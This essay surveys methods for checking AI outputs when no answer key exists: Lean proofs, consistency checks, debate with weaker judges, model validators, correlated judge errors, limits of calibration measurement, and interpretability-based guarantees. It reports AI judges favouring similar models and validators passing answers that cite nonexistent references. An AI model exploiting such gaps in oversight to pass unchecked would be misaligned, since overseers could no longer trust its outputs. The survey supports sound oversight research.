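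A formal proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found the Lean proof did not match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI suggests its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians who study the paper are not studying the argument the computer checked.

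OpenAI has not released its 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. A committee of five physicists first wants to be convinced that the proof is correct, so outsiders cannot yet read it or run a checker on it.

### Consistency checks

Most subjects have no equivalent of Lean. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look instead for sets of questions whose true answers must fit together. If questions *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on have a relation *P*, and their true answers must therefore have a relation *Q*, a consistent model *f* satisfies

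*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⟹ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …).

When the model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

Some errors in a model's forecasts can be found before the outcome is known. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that more than half of US senators will be women in 2035, and also a 60% chance that this will not happen. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%. Whatever the correct probability is, at least one of the forecasts is off by 10 points or more.

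Fluri and colleagues ran four such checks on two OpenAI models from 2023. The table shows how often the violation exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| An event and its negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Different wordings of one question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

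Bayes' rule requires that P(*A* | *B*)P(*B*) = P(*B* | *A*)P(*A*), since both sides are the probability that *A* and *B* both happen. The results for this check look worse partly because the researchers took the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of just over 0.04 counts as more than 0.2. GPT-4's improvement over the older model was still small on this check.

Fluri and colleagues found that even the full Leela Chess Zero engine makes evaluation mistakes that an amateur could recognize. Without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring a position does not change who should win. Yet in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). In another position, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but lowered it to zero after its own recommended move was played. Searching eight times as many positions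 reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The changes under rotation and mirroring also show that Leela's mechanism does not follow the board's symmetries exactly.

Passing the checks does little to show that a model's answers are accurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question satisfies the negation rule and Bayes' rule, and gives the same answer to every wording, without knowing anything about the subject. Improving a model's results on one check may not improve its results on the others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but inconsistency between different wordings rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

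### Judges who know less than the system

Consistency checks can find errors but can't confirm that an answer is right. To confirm it, a tester may have to rely on a judge who could not have produced the answer. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using debate to help the judge. Two AI systems argue for different answers and criticize each other's arguments, and the judge picks a winner. The method depends on it being harder to defend a lie than to expose one.

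To test whether a judge chooses correctly, researchers need questions that they can answer but the judge cannot. In several experiments, the questions were about a long story that only the debaters could read. When Julian Michael and others used human debaters in 2023, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and others used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. For language-model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

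These are large gains, but hiding a story from the judge is a fairly easy test for debate. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were real, so the judge had some reliable facts. This differs from giving a judge a whole proof that they can't follow. A 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and others found that debate helped weaker model judges when they lacked a text the debaters could see, but results were mixed when the judges were only less capable than the debaters. In an earlier experiment, single written arguments without replies did not improve people's accuracy.

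Judges can also ask a model for help. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and others let people discuss hard questions with an unreliable language model, and the pairs did substantially better than either the people or the model alone. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) say that evaluators may need such help when tasks reach or exceed expert level. They warn that evaluation becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

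#### Model validators on unsolved questions

Some testers leave the first round of judging entirely to models. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 questions that had gone unanswered on Stack Exchange websites for at least two years. They then built validators, procedures in which language models look for reasons to reject an answer. In one stage, a model reads only the answer, guesses the question and compares its guess with the real one. Later stages check the facts and logic, and then whether the whole answer is correct.

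Since the questions had no known answers, Nie and colleagues tested the validators on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test with an answer key. The most accurate validator, which combined two models, gave the right verdict on 85.4% of 500 answers. Only about 13% of the answers were correct, so a validator that rejected everything would have done better, at about 87%.

The published rates imply that 40 answers passed this validator and 16 of them were correct. An answer that passed therefore had a 40% chance of being correct, compared with 13% for all answers. But the validator also rejected most of the correct answers, 49 out of 65.

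On the unsolved questions, a simpler validator that used only one model passed answers to 144 of the 500. People could check 91 of these and judged 10 of them, or 11%, to be correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, 31% of the answers that the same validator passed were correct. The validator could have worked equally well on both sets if only about 4% of the answers to the unsolved questions were right to begin with. Many of the wrong answers it passed cited references that do not exist.

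The validators were also unreliable for comparing systems. Nie and colleagues ranked the same models with six validators, and four different models came first, depending on the validator. Only the strongest validator reproduced the true order. A claim that one system outperforms another on unsolved questions could therefore depend on the choice of validator, and Nie and colleagues advise against building leaderboards from validators alone.

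#### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges accepts 10% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, all three accept a wrong answer only 0.1% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, they accept it 10% of the time, as often as a single judge would.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are. Goel and colleagues adapted error consistency, which counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong. Their version counts them as agreeing only if they favour the same wrong answer, and it uses the probabilities the models give to each option. Among 130 language models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their accuracy. The study compared only models from different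 developers, so companies building new models from their own old ones does not fully explain the pattern.

Models also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Across nine judges, the correlation between similarity and the judge's score averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). Using a judge from another company reduces the problem but may not remove it.

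These experiments used multiple-choice tests and models from 2024 or earlier, and they show a correlation, not a cause. They are also mildly relevant to conclusion (4), because if similar mistakes are a sign of similar mechanisms, as Geirhos and others argued for image networks, the most accurate models were becoming more alike inside. Using a different architecture, Mamba, did not seem to make the mistakes much more varied. Similar training data could explain the similar mistakes just as well.

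### What nobody can measure without true answers

A model's confidence could be a useful guide where nobody can check its answers, but only if the model is well calibrated, so that, for example, it is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) argues that testers can't measure calibration without a set of known correct answers.

A model's calibration error is the average gap between its confidence in its answers and the share of answers given with that confidence that are right. If a model gives 1,000 answers, all with 90% confidence, its calibration error is 0 if 900 are right and 0.9 if none are. The questions, answers and stated confidence could be identical in both cases, as could the model's explanations and its opinions of its own work. A method that uses only this information must give the same estimate both times, so it will be wrong by at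 least 0.45 in at least one case. Asking more questions or using a more capable model as the judge doesn't change this.

Wang states that the worst-case error is at least 0.5, but the proof assumes a gap of 1 at every level of confidence. A model with 90% confidence would then need an accuracy of 190%. If accuracy is kept between 0 and 100%, the worst-case error is between 0.25 and 0.5, depending on the model's confidence. That is still far too large for the estimate to be useful, so the main conclusion still holds.

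The claim that self-evaluation gives "zero information" is too strong as a description of ordinary practice. The theorem covers the worst case, in which nothing is known about how the answers relate to the truth. Nie and colleagues knew how often their validators were right on Humanity's Last Exam. They used labels from one set of questions and assumed that the validators would perform similarly on another. Wang's own data are also less clear than the theorem. On MMLU, the correlation between a model's confidence and the size of its calibration gap ranged from 0.39 to 0.53. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that they are zero.

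#### What added information can do

The simplest remedy is to check some of the answers. With *m* checked answers, an error rate of ε and a limit *L* on how quickly the gap can change with confidence, Wang finds that the best possible estimate is typically off by about

(*L*ε / *m*)^(1/3).

A tester who can choose which confidence levels to check can reduce this to about √(ε/*m*), but fixed benchmarks don't allow that choice. With *L* = 1, an error rate of 10% and 1,000 checked answers, the two formulas give 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constant factors.

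Even with labels, very accurate models are difficult to assess because their errors are rare. If a model is wrong once in 1,000 answers, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no errors. Wang shows that when a sample is expected to contain fewer than about one error, testers can't reliably detect calibration errors as large as the error rate.

Logical relations between questions can also help, although Wang's theorem does not include them. Suppose a model gives 60% confidence to each of 500 events and also to each of their negations. Exactly one statement in each pair is true, so the model is right half the time when it is 60% confident. The tester can therefore calculate its calibration error, 0.1, without any labels. This works only because the model is inconsistent. If it had given each event 60% and each negation 40%, the tester could not learn anything about its accuracy from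 these relations.

Wang accepts that knowledge of the model's internals can help if it narrows the possible calibration gaps to a family described by a few numbers. For example, if researchers established that a model's confidence was too high by the same amount on every question, testers would only need enough labels to estimate that amount. Access to the weights without such a result does not remove the limit.

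### When internals can replace checking

People who know how a system works sometimes do not need to check its individual answers. Engineers can show that a pocket calculator's circuits add correctly, so nobody has to test every sum. To do without such checks for a trained network, researchers would need a proof that an algorithm always gives the right answer and evidence that the network follows that algorithm on every input.

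The clock algorithm for modular addition meets the first condition, since cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) is largest when *c* is the right answer. The second condition is harder to meet, because the trained network matched this formula only roughly. A proof about the network would have to show that the differences from the formula are never large enough to produce a wrong answer. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and others proved results of this kind for small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. They used their knowledge of the mechanism to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation than testing every input. A more faithful account of the mechanism gave a tighter guarantee.

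No one has a comparable proof for a large language model, and the causal evidence described earlier usually covers only a small part of the network on a narrow set of questions. Such evidence can still help testers decide what to check. If researchers found that a Go network counts some empty points twice when stones form a ring, they would know to test it on rings, which ordinary games rarely contain.

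Inferring a mechanism from a correct answer is much weaker, because many mechanisms can produce the same answer. In July 2025 an OpenAI language model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools, while DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a neural network with formal methods. A grader can accept a solution from either system without knowing how the system found it.

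The October manuscripts leave the same question open. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all the results came from one AI agent answering one prompt, but the Navier–Stokes solution came from a large group of agents. We know this from reports about how OpenAI ran the model, not from the proofs. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI did not publish the prompts.

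The origin of some of the ideas is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Lean can't settle this because it only checks whether each step of a proof follows from the previous ones.
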